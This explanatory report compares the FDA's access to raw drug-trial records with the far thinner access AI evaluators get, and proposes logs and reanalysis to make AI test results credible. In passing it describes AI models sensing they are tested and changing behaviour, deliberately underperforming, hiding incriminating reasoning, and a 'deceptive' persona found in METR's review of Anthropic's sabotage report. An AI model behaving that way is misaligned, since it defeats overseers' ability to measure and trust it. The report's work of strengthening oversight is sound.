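# Access to raw data and test sites: what drug regulators get, what AI evaluators get, and what would make AI test results credible

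## What can be checked in a drug trial and in an AI test

Drug companies and AI companies both test their own products. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The company runs the trials and has a stake in the results, so the FDA does not rely on the company's summary. The agency receives a record for each patient, can repeat the company's calculations, and can send inspectors to the clinics to compare the company's data with the hospital charts.

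A company that trains an advanced AI model also runs its own tests, publishes some of the results and often concludes that the model is safe enough to release. Outsiders who want to check that conclusion have much less information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers usually send the model inputs and read its outputs, learn little about how the company built it, and get days rather than weeks for the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders usually get anything non-public through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

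A sponsor is the company that runs a drug trial. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides on its release. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests the model or examines the developer's safety claims. How much an outsider can verify depends on what records exist and who may look at them. Following a single fact from start to finish is the easiest way to see this.

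### A heart attack in a drug trial

In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman joins a trial of a new painkiller and has a heart attack seven months later. The first records of the event are the heart tracing, blood results and doctor's notes from the hospital that treats her. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of the international standard for running trials, calls these source records. The term also covers symptom reports that patients enter themselves and readings from wearable sensors. The FDA's *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice (GCP)* (2025) is the American edition.

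The investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at that clinic, then enters the heart attack on a case report form, which collects the facts that the trial's plan requires. The sponsor merges the forms from every clinic into patient-level data, a dataset with one record per participant rather than averages and summaries. A statistician counts the heart attacks in each group and finds, say, 31 among patients on the drug and 24 in an equally large group on placebo. The sponsor claims in its application to the FDA that the drug does not measurably raise the risk of a heart attack.

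The woman's heart attack can be lost at any of these steps. The investigator might write "chest pain" on the form, the sponsor might rule that the event came too long after her last dose to count, or the statistician might leave out everyone who had stopped taking the drug. If twelve heart attacks in the drug group were lost this way, the true count would be 43 against 24, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Nobody could discover the missing cases from the claim in the application.

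The FDA can trace a drug trial's results back to the original patient records. Under the FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*, an investigator must keep a case history for each participant, including the hospital chart and nurses' notes, and must let FDA staff see, copy and verify it on request. The investigator can withhold patients' names unless the FDA needs to study particular cases more closely or has reason to believe that the records do not describe real cases. The application generally contains tables of patient data and case report forms, according to eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, the federal code's section on new drug applications. For electronic records, FDA guidance describes identifiers for individual data items, which help inspectors examine the audit trail, a log of who entered or changed a value and when.

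### A break-in in an AI test

A developer might want to know whether its new model can break into a computer network. Staff build a closed practice network, hide a file on one of the machines, give the model hacking tools and instruct it to fetch the file. The model issues commands, reads the results and tries something else, until it has the file or runs out of budget. The transcript is the complete log of the attempt, including the inputs, the outputs, the tool use and sometimes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

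A grader marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The grader may be a person, a short program or another AI model. The developer runs the task perhaps fifty times and publishes the success rate in a table in the model's accompanying report. If the rate is low, the developer argues that the model would be of little use to criminals.

Data can also be missing from an AI test. A tool may have crashed halfway through, the model may have refused to take part, or the computing budget may have been too small for a task of that length. A refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the skill. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that bring out a model's full ability in a test. When elicitation is poor, a low score reflects the testers' effort more than the model's limits.

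Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, which are harmful things a model could do if a user asked or if it tried, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. They also look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving a user or working around a restriction without being told to. And they attack the safeguards, meaning the trained refusals and the filters that block misuse. Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the model. Refusals get in the way of measuring a capability, so Charnock and colleagues describe tests on a variant without them. Evaluators testing safeguards need the version that customers will use.

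Only a few organisations do this work at the most advanced developers. METR, a research nonprofit, mainly measures how much a model can do on its own. Its website lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR accepts no payment for the work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research, a London group, specialises in deception and the hidden pursuit of goals. Governments also test models, and the UK does so through its AI Security Institute. All of them depend on developers for early access, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

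The table sets the two chains side by side.

| Step | In a drug trial | Who can normally see it | In an AI test | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A patient has a heart attack | The patient and the hospital | A model attempts a break-in | Whoever runs the test |
| First record | Hospital chart | The clinic, the sponsor's monitors, the FDA on request | Transcript | Whoever runs the test; outsiders seldom see the developer's own |
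| Coding of the event | Case report form and patient-level dataset | The sponsor and the FDA | The grader's mark for each attempt | Whoever runs the test |
| Analysis | Count of heart attacks in each group | The sponsor and the FDA, which can redo it | Success rate in a table | Everyone sees the published figure; few outsiders can recompute it |
| Claim | "Does not raise the risk" | The sponsor and the FDA; the public sees the approved label | "Safe enough to release" | Everyone, if the developer publishes it |

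The FDA sees nearly everything about drug trials that it did not run. An AI evaluator sees a good deal about its own tests but very little about the developer's, which often provide most of the evidence behind a release. An evaluator with a few days can repeat only a fraction of the developer's tests, so most of the developer's reported results go unchecked.

### Two skeptics

People distrust AI companies for two opposite reasons. One kind of reader, the concealment skeptic, suspects that a company hides danger to release a profitable model on schedule. Brundage and colleagues give grounds for this suspicion. They note that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", and that companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries.

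The hype skeptic suspects the reverse, that a company exaggerates danger because frightening abilities are good publicity or because alarm leads to rules that suit the company. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports a version of this view, in which the term "frontier AI" is itself hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical doomsday scenarios. The suspicion about rules is also plausible. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, favours strict oversight but concedes that high compliance costs could limit the number of developers and benefit the large companies already in the market.

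If a developer reports that its model failed all fifty attempts at the practice break-in, the concealment skeptic would want the fifty transcripts, to see whether the model lacked the skill or whether it refused, ran out of budget or met a broken tool. If the developer announces that a model broke into a network unaided, the hype skeptic would want the transcript, the instructions and a description of the target, to check whether staff gave it hints or switched off defences that a real company would have. The hype skeptic would also want to know how many attempts failed before the one in the announcement.

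Drug regulators and AI evaluators want much the same documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability the model has. They argue that it also reduces false positives, where evaluators overstate the danger, if there is enough time and resources to rerun tests. They base this on how testing works and do not measure how many errors of either kind extra access would remove.

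Drug regulation gives less guidance on the hype skeptic's worry because the FDA developed its checks while regulating companies whose bias was predictable. A sponsor gains when its drug looks safe and effective, and it has little reason to overstate the side effects.

### How models differ from drugs

The AI evaluator's biggest advantage is being able to repeat a test. The FDA rarely runs trials itself, and a multi-stage trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. No one can repeat the woman's heart attack under better observation, so the regulator has to depend on records. An evaluator with access to the model can run the break-in task again for the price of the computing. However, the same prompt can produce a different transcript each time, so a rerun can test the success rate but cannot confirm what happened in a particular attempt. A rerun also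 requires the same model, and developers often replace models. Charnock and colleagues therefore include continued access to superseded versions among the conditions for independent replication.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop on medical AI, contrasts the stable chemical composition of drugs with AI systems that change through updates, retraining and the setting in which people use them. Participants repeatedly compared AI to drugs, and the paper accepts the analogy as a rule of thumb but denies that these changes make AI impossible to evaluate. They do affect what testers need to record, since a test result means little without the exact model version, prompts, tools and budget, much as a trial result means little without the dose. Test results also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding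 may become misleading within days or weeks.

An AI model may infer from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, and may then behave better, or less capably, than it would elsewhere. Patients in drug trials also sometimes guess whether they are on the drug or the placebo, but a guess does not stop a heart attack. Trials also guard against guessing by blinding, which keeps participants, and often staff, unaware of who receives which. Blinding has no ready equivalent in AI tests because the clues are in the task itself. Evaluators can at least search the chain of thought for signs that the model identified the task as a possible test, which is another reason for them to have the full transcript as well as the grade.

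According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, approval before sale works for medical products because experts broadly agree on how they cause harm, and the harm starts when the product reaches consumers. How AI models cause harm is less clear. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer uses it only internally, in which case a check at the point of sale comes too late.

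### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Calls to copy the FDA became common in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate that May for an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment, and 43 submissions to a government consultation on AI accountability mentioned the agency. *Safe before sale* tried to work out the details, using interviews with 20 experts. It drew mainly on the FDA's regime for the riskiest medical devices, not the one for drugs. The institute thought the features that would transfer included legal powers to obtain trial results and patient data, a burden of proof on the company, and approval gates, which are points where a product cannot proceed until the regulator finds the evidence sufficient. It wanted regulators to examine the critical safety evidence directly, with tiers of access to protect trade secrets. Because nobody yet knew what developers should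 have to prove about a model, it suggested starting with light approval requirements and strong transparency, so that the regulator could learn.

Others doubted that approval fits general-purpose models. The AI Now Institute (2024), a US policy group, argued that the FDA's approach suits specific applications best, where someone can say what "safe and effective" means, and may be unworkable for the underlying model. It still valued a principle it drew from drug review, that the manufacturer has to prove safety rather than the public having to prove harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper "An FDA for AI" from the same year, supported approval for the most advanced models, but only after governments had taken a series of preparatory steps.

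In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said that new models should be released only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much narrower. It does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026), and the presidential adviser David Sacks stressed that it expressly rules out a new licensing scheme (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) questioned whether the order was really "voluntary", because the administration later used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

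The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that industry and government might settle on an AI regulator like FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked in October for one modelled on the FDA instead.

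Most of this dispute is about whether developers should need permission to release a model, but a regulator can have access to records without the power to grant or refuse that permission. The FDA, for example, requires an investigator to keep clinic records for two years even if the sponsor drops the drug and never applies to sell it. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues for giving regulators both powers because a company has a much stronger reason to hand over enough evidence when the regulator can stop a sale.

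## Getting every result, not only those the company selects

A regulator with a right to see records still has to know which records exist. An inspector could check every hospital chart from one trial and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company had run four other trials with worse results and not disclosed them. A checker therefore first needs a complete list of the company's tests, including those that failed, stopped early or produced unwelcome results. The FDA gets something close to such a list, while AI evaluators mostly see the tests that the developer chose to write up.

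### Why it is hard to hide a drug trial from the FDA

Before giving an unapproved drug to people in the United States, a sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA, which can put the trial on hold. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, also reviews the plan. The agency, the committee and the staff of every clinic involved therefore know about the trial before the first patient takes a dose, so the sponsor can't hide its existence from them if the drug disappoints.

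The sponsor must also write a plan for the trial, called the protocol. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* that the protocol must set out in advance exactly how the sponsor will collect and analyse the data. The sponsor must later report the results that those methods produced. The central commitment is the primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded, which for an antidepressant might be the change in a depression score after eight weeks. Without that commitment, a sponsor could measure a dozen things, find one that improved and present it as the trial's main aim.

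Public registration serves people outside the agency. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and holds more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026).

The application to sell the drug is the sponsor's last chance to leave something out. The federal rule in eCFR requires the applicant to report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, plus any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. Several of the specific requirements cover material that a sponsor might want to omit.

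| What a sponsor might prefer to leave out | What the application must include |
|---|---|
| A controlled trial that it abandoned or never fully analysed | The protocol, with a brief description of the results and status |
| Patients who died, or who dropped out because of a side effect | The case report form for each one, whether or not anyone blames the drug, including patients on placebo |
| Patients whose results pull down the average | Data on each patient in each well-controlled study |
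| Bad news that arrives during the review | A safety update four months after the application, and again when the FDA asks |
| Trouble abroad | A list of countries where the drug has left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness |

The FDA can waive some of the forms, and it can agree before the sponsor applies that certain tables are not relevant to safety or effectiveness, but the sponsor cannot decide this alone.

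The application must also give the numbers of the INDs it refers to, and FDA guidance asks for a table of all studies and a list of investigators. A reviewer can compare that table with the FDA's own record of trials, some of which sponsors reported years earlier, and ask about any missing from the table. The comparison works less well for trials run abroad without an IND. Sponsors must report these trials too, but the FDA may have no earlier record of them.

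### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

For a long time doctors had no such list. They learned about drugs from medical journals, and a company could decide not to submit a disappointing trial. Turner and colleagues measured how much difference this made. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, including some from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and asked the manufacturer if they found none.

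The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published articles on 51 of the trials, and 48 of those articles (94%) presented a positive result.

About half of the gap came from 22 negative or questionable trials that were never published. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published, compared with 14 of the 36 that the FDA considered negative or questionable. If all 51 published trials had been reported in line with the FDA's judgments, 37 of them, or 73%, would have looked positive. But only three of the 14 were reported as negative or questionable. The other 11, which account for the rest of the gap, had failed on their primary outcome, but their articles highlighted a different, favourable result. Nine of those articles left out the primary outcome.

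The average benefit over placebo looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. On the usual scale, which divides the difference between the groups by the spread of patients' scores, it was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs did help on average, so selective publication exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

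A list of trials alone would have exposed the 22 missing failures but not the 11 trials with a substituted result. The FDA could detect those substitutions because it also had the protocols, which specified each trial's primary outcome before anyone knew the results.

Publication has improved since then. Trial registration became a requirement in 2005, and a 2007 law required sponsors to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), which covered 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative trials were published as negative, compared with about one in ten negative trials of the older drugs. The published trials exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05, half the 0.10 found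 for the older drugs. The study covers only the benefits of one class of drug, not the side effects, and it cannot prove that the new rules caused the improvement. Earlier studies with similar methods found the same kind of bias, though less of it, in trials of schizophrenia and anxiety drugs.

The FDA had seven trials on file for vilazodone, one of the newer drugs. Two were positive, and both had a registry number and a journal article. The other five were negative and had neither, so a doctor who searched public sources diligently would have found only the two positive trials.

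### What AI developers provide instead

AI developers have no equivalent of the IND, so an evaluator has no earlier file to compare with a developer's account of its tests. The main public document is the model report, also called a system card, which describes the safety testing of a newly released model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share more detail with particular outside organisations, such as government AI safety institutes.

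McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. This helps readers judge the tests in a report, but they would need a record from another source to discover any test the developer left out.

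Governments may get only a summary of a developer's risk assessments. SB 53, a California law quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires the largest developers to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. A drug application must include the studies and the patient data as well as a summary.

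Evaluators who want to know more than this often have to rely on an attestation, which is a company's statement that something is true, provided instead of the records that would show it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic let METR examine one of its safety arguments at length. Anthropic had argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called the exercise a pilot for the kind of internal and external review that its policy might one day require.

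According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), from 20 August onwards the reviewers had drafts of the report with and without redactions, and a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. They also had sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's tendencies, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that the model fell below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. They could ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model. METR considered the redactions reasonable because they covered technical details that might help competitors. The review does not mention an inventory of all the tests that Anthropic had run.

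Much of what the reviewers needed to know was missing from the documents they had, so METR wrote an assurance checklist of ten assumptions and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. A third was that Anthropic knew of no reason why the test results would be especially misleading. Anthropic answered all ten with brief explanations. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

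METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact those volunteers and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. A single interview could have revealed little beyond a glaring falsehood on a subject that this employee knew well.

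The reviewers achieved more with follow-up questions. They asked for further detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive" persona in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had reported a concern. They also asked about the chain of thought. If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and their absence is then weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Its first answer was an attestation that proved unreliable even though the company was cooperating.

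An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The final version lists 9 and 3, some of them new. METR called a disagreement "significant" if it added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion, and it rated no issue critical. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing about them, and that Anthropic's tests could miss this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model was not very capable. It also recommended that Anthropic collect and document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers. A company's statement that it found no worrying incidents depends on how hard it looked and what it wrote down.

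Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. In the thread announcing the review, METR said that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and that its current practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the process. The review is therefore weaker evidence if the developer is evasive, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is.

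In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests of the model's tendencies had missed. METR would have been less confident had the public not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence from public use is valuable because Anthropic did not select it. METR published separate reviews of the original report and a revised one, and did the same for a section of Anthropic's next risk report (METR, 2026), so readers can see what changed in response to criticism. In a pilot with several companies, none had the right to approve the resulting industry-wide publication, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

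### Twenty versions of one test

Suppose a developer prepares 20 versions of the practice break-in, with slightly different instructions, tools or time limits, and runs each version 50 times. If the differences don't matter and the model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt, each version will produce five successes on average. But any one version has about an 11% chance of producing two or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The developer can then publish only that version's result and truthfully report a success rate of 4% or less.

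A developer that wanted to impress investors or alarm politicians could use the same runs. Any one version has about a 12% chance of producing eight or more successes, and there is over a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The developer can then truthfully report a success rate of 16% or more, at least four times the other figure, for the same model on the same day. An evaluator who received all fifty transcripts from the published version would find nothing wrong with them. The full set of 1,000 attempts would contain about 100 successes, a rate of 10%, give or take two points.

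If the versions do differ, publishing the highest score can be the right choice. A criminal would also look for the instructions and tools that work best, so the highest score may be the most relevant for judging danger. Readers still need to know that it was the highest of 20.

Companies could also select results on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of every version they submitted. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company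 whose models compete on the site. The site's operators objected that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. That policy stops a company from advertising a score for a version it never releases, but the company can still release whichever version happened to score best.

Nobody outside the company can correct for this selection afterwards. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, point out that the correction depends on how many versions the company tried and how similar they were, and the public knows neither. If the company tried 27 versions, a convincing lead would have to be as large as if it had made between 5 and 19 unrelated attempts, depending on how similar the versions were. Yang and Chen can only calculate how many hidden attempts there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing.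 For one third-place result on another leaderboard, as few as three versions were enough.

Choices about the test can change the score much more than luck, which is often the smaller problem. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models and found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two forms needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole test procedure rather than a change in the model. A cruder rule for recognising refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five secondary findings. Vaccaro tested whether models, like people, are swayed by an irrelevant number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and analysis, the results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other,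 so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion.

A log started before testing would expose this kind of selection. Before the first run, the developer would send an outside body an entry for each planned version of the test, listing the exact model, instructions, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. The developer would also name the version that counts as the main result, much as a drug sponsor names a primary outcome. The transcript and score from every run would then be added to the entry. In the example, an evaluator who opened the log would see 20 entries, though the developer had reported only one, and could ask about the other 19. The evaluator would also see if the developer had switched to a different main result.

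*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before deciding on release, developers register the harms they will test for, how they will sample and what result would change their decision. A checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes whether a test's builders published a verifiable plan for it beforehand. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is about policing dangerous research rather than checking test results, but it suggests that software could handle much of the registration and make it far faster than the review of drug trials.

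Gringras calls advance registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", but his own study shows that it is practical. He registered the plan for more than 60,000 scored answers. He then discovered that one set of questions, meant to test whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, did not measure that. He filed an addendum with a new set, kept the old one as a comparison and reported both, so readers can see what he changed.

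A developer's engineers also make many trial runs to get a test working, and if they had to register each one, they might just learn to ignore the rule. Vaccaro handles this in the template by separating exploratory work from the final test and asking researchers to disclose how many wordings and models they tried. Runs that never enter the log are a harder problem. A drug trial needs patients, clinics and an ethics committee, all of whom can contradict a company that denies the trial took place. An extra AI test takes seconds and costs pennies, by Vaccaro's estimate, and it can leave no trace in the published work. The only evidence of it may come from the developer's staff and computing records, so an outsider who wants to confirm that the log is complete has to be able to question the staff and inspect the records.

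## Repeating the analysis from the raw records

Once a checker knows which tests exist, the next step is to reanalyze the records behind a result to see whether they support it. The FDA does this routinely for new drugs. Its reviewers check the sponsor's arithmetic and also redo the analysis with different assumptions, because an error-free calculation can still give the most flattering of several defensible answers.

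### How FDA reviewers rework a trial

The sponsor sends the agency patient-level data as files in standard formats. One set of files holds what the clinics recorded, such as every blood pressure reading and its date. Another holds the variables that the sponsor's statisticians derived from those records, such as whether each patient counts as having improved. The sponsor also supplies the programs that turn the second set into the main results. Because all sponsors lay out their files the same way, a reviewer new to the trial can quickly find every patient who died or stopped treatment.

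The reviewer starts by running the analysis set out in the protocol and comparing the result with the sponsor's. The results may differ because of a mistake or because the sponsor took a step it did not write down. A match confirms only that the sponsor did the calculation it described.

The reviewer next checks the assumptions, and the hardest are often those about missing patients. Suppose that 200 people take a new painkiller and 200 take a placebo. In the drug group, 50 drop out and 100 of the remaining 150 report relief. In the placebo group, 20 drop out and 90 of the remaining 180 report relief. If the sponsor counts only the people who finished, the success rate is 67% for the drug and 50% for the placebo, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the reviewer counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates are 50% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain.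 Both calculations use the same accurate records. The fairer choice depends on why people left, so the reviewer looks up the reasons. Someone who quit because the drug made them sick got no lasting relief from it, but the reviewer can infer very little from someone who left because they moved to another city.

*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an older FDA description of the process, gives this kind of disagreement as a typical reason for reanalysis. A reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor about which patients to count can define a different group and test the claim again. If a medical reviewer gets a different answer from the sponsor's, they will probably ask the statistical reviewer to redo the analysis too.

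Reviewers also look for groups of patients who fare worse than average, and for harms that are not visible in the main result. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes three cancer drugs for which researchers in Beijing compared the published articles with the FDA's own analysis. For olaparib, the FDA found that prostate cancer patients without a variation in the BRCA genes might do worse on the drug, which readers could not have seen from the published article. The FDA approved the drug only for patients with the variation. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy, the FDA found more deaths from side effects in the first 90 days of treatment. For sotorasib, it found that the trial doctors' readings of scans favoured the drug, and that the sponsor had prompted second readings that changed the interim results,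 but it let the drug keep its provisional approval. The Beijing researchers chose these examples because the FDA had found something, so they can't be used to estimate how often reanalysis finds a problem.

When something in the datasets looks odd, the reviewer can go back to individual case report forms. Each reviewer then writes an assessment, a senior official decides, and any disagreements stay on file. In its account of a 2020 workshop on a new review process, the FDA promised that the published review would include reviewers' dissents. The process also added clinical data scientists to review teams, because reviewers had asked to spend more time thinking about safety and effectiveness and less time searching through data.

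This work takes skilled staff. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine whom Craven interviewed in September 2025, noted that the FDA had recently cut its workforce substantially and that its budget was shrinking. The agency was also holding far fewer of the public expert meetings where its reanalyses become known. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI tool called Elsa that can summarise side-effect reports and write code. It could speed up the routine steps, but a reviewer who relied on its summary without opening the case files would again be using a secondhand account of the data.

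### The heart attacks in the RECORD trial

Reanalysis can also clear a company. The best-documented case is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague pooled the results of many short trials and found more heart attacks among patients on the drug. GSK's main defence was the RECORD trial, which European regulators had commissioned when they approved the drug in 2000, according to the BMJ article *Rosiglitazone* (2010). RECORD followed 4,447 patients who took either rosiglitazone or a standard alternative (metformin or a sulfonylurea).

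RECORD was open-label, meaning doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. A committee of physicians who did not know which drug each patient was taking decided which events counted as heart attacks or strokes, but it could judge only the events reported to it. A doctor who trusted rosiglitazone might not report a borderline heart attack in a patient taking it.

Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the FDA, read 549 of the trial's case report forms from 56 clinics and found missing events, missing information and doubtful rulings, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. Problems that favoured rosiglitazone outnumbered the others by four to one. domain-b (2010), citing the New York Times, reported that the trial had not counted serious heart problems in at least a dozen patients on the drug. Marciniak told a panel of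 outside advisers in July 2010 that he would have rejected the trial's design as biased.

Other FDA officials drew a different conclusion from the same trial. Drug Discovery and Development reported that Ellis Unger, a senior official in the drug centre, called Marciniak's evidence of bias "exploratory" and found the results "largely free of bias, and very reassuring". Unger's best evidence was that patients on rosiglitazone had not died more often, since a doctor is much less likely to overlook a death than a mild heart attack. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Marciniak vs. Unger* (2010) traced part of the dispute to different ideas of what a reviewer should do with a company's data.

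Nancy Geller of the National Institutes of Health, a panel member, said that re-judging every event was one of the few ways to learn anything from RECORD. In September 2010 the FDA kept the drug on sale under severe restrictions and required GSK to commission this re-judging. Prescriptions fell from 5.1 million in 2008 to about 12,600 in 2012.

*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic group, did the work. A computer program scanned GSK's electronic data for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, and clinical staff read the forms and free-text notes for events the program had missed. Together, they found 2,911 possible events and set aside 701 that were duplicates or turned out to be nothing. Two physicians independently judged each of the remaining 2,210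 without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and a committee of at least three settled disagreements. The original trial had sent its judges only deaths and hospital admissions.

The table compares the two sets of results. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and a ratio above 1 means the rate was higher on rosiglitazone. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data.

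| Outcome | Patients, original count (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Hazard ratio, original | Patients, Duke's count (rosiglitazone / comparison) | Hazard ratio, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death, heart attack or stroke | 154 / 165 | 0.93 (0.74–1.15) | 181 / 188 | 0.95 (0.78–1.17) |
| Heart attack | 64 / 56 | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 68 / 60 | 1.13 (0.80–1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 / 63 | 0.72 (0.49–1.06) | 50 / 63 | 0.79 (0.54–1.14) |
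| Death from any cause | 136 / 157 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) | 139 / 160 | 0.86 (0.68–1.08) |

Marciniak was right that RECORD had missed heart attacks. Duke's physicians counted 11 that the original committee had not, 5 in patients on rosiglitazone and 6 in patients on the other drugs. They also rejected 3 that the committee had accepted. Each group ended up with 4 more patients who had had a heart attack, and the ratio between the groups barely changed. The two committees disagreed on the cause of 52 of the 251 deaths that both had judged, mostly because Duke's physicians called a death "unknown" when the file held little information. The changed rulings did not favour either drug, so the comparison held.

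Marciniak may have found such a lopsided pattern because of how he reviewed the files. FDA colleagues pointed out that he was not properly blinded, since he had blacked out the drug names himself before reviewing the same files. A reviewer who suspects a drug and knows which patients took it will probably read those patients' files more carefully.

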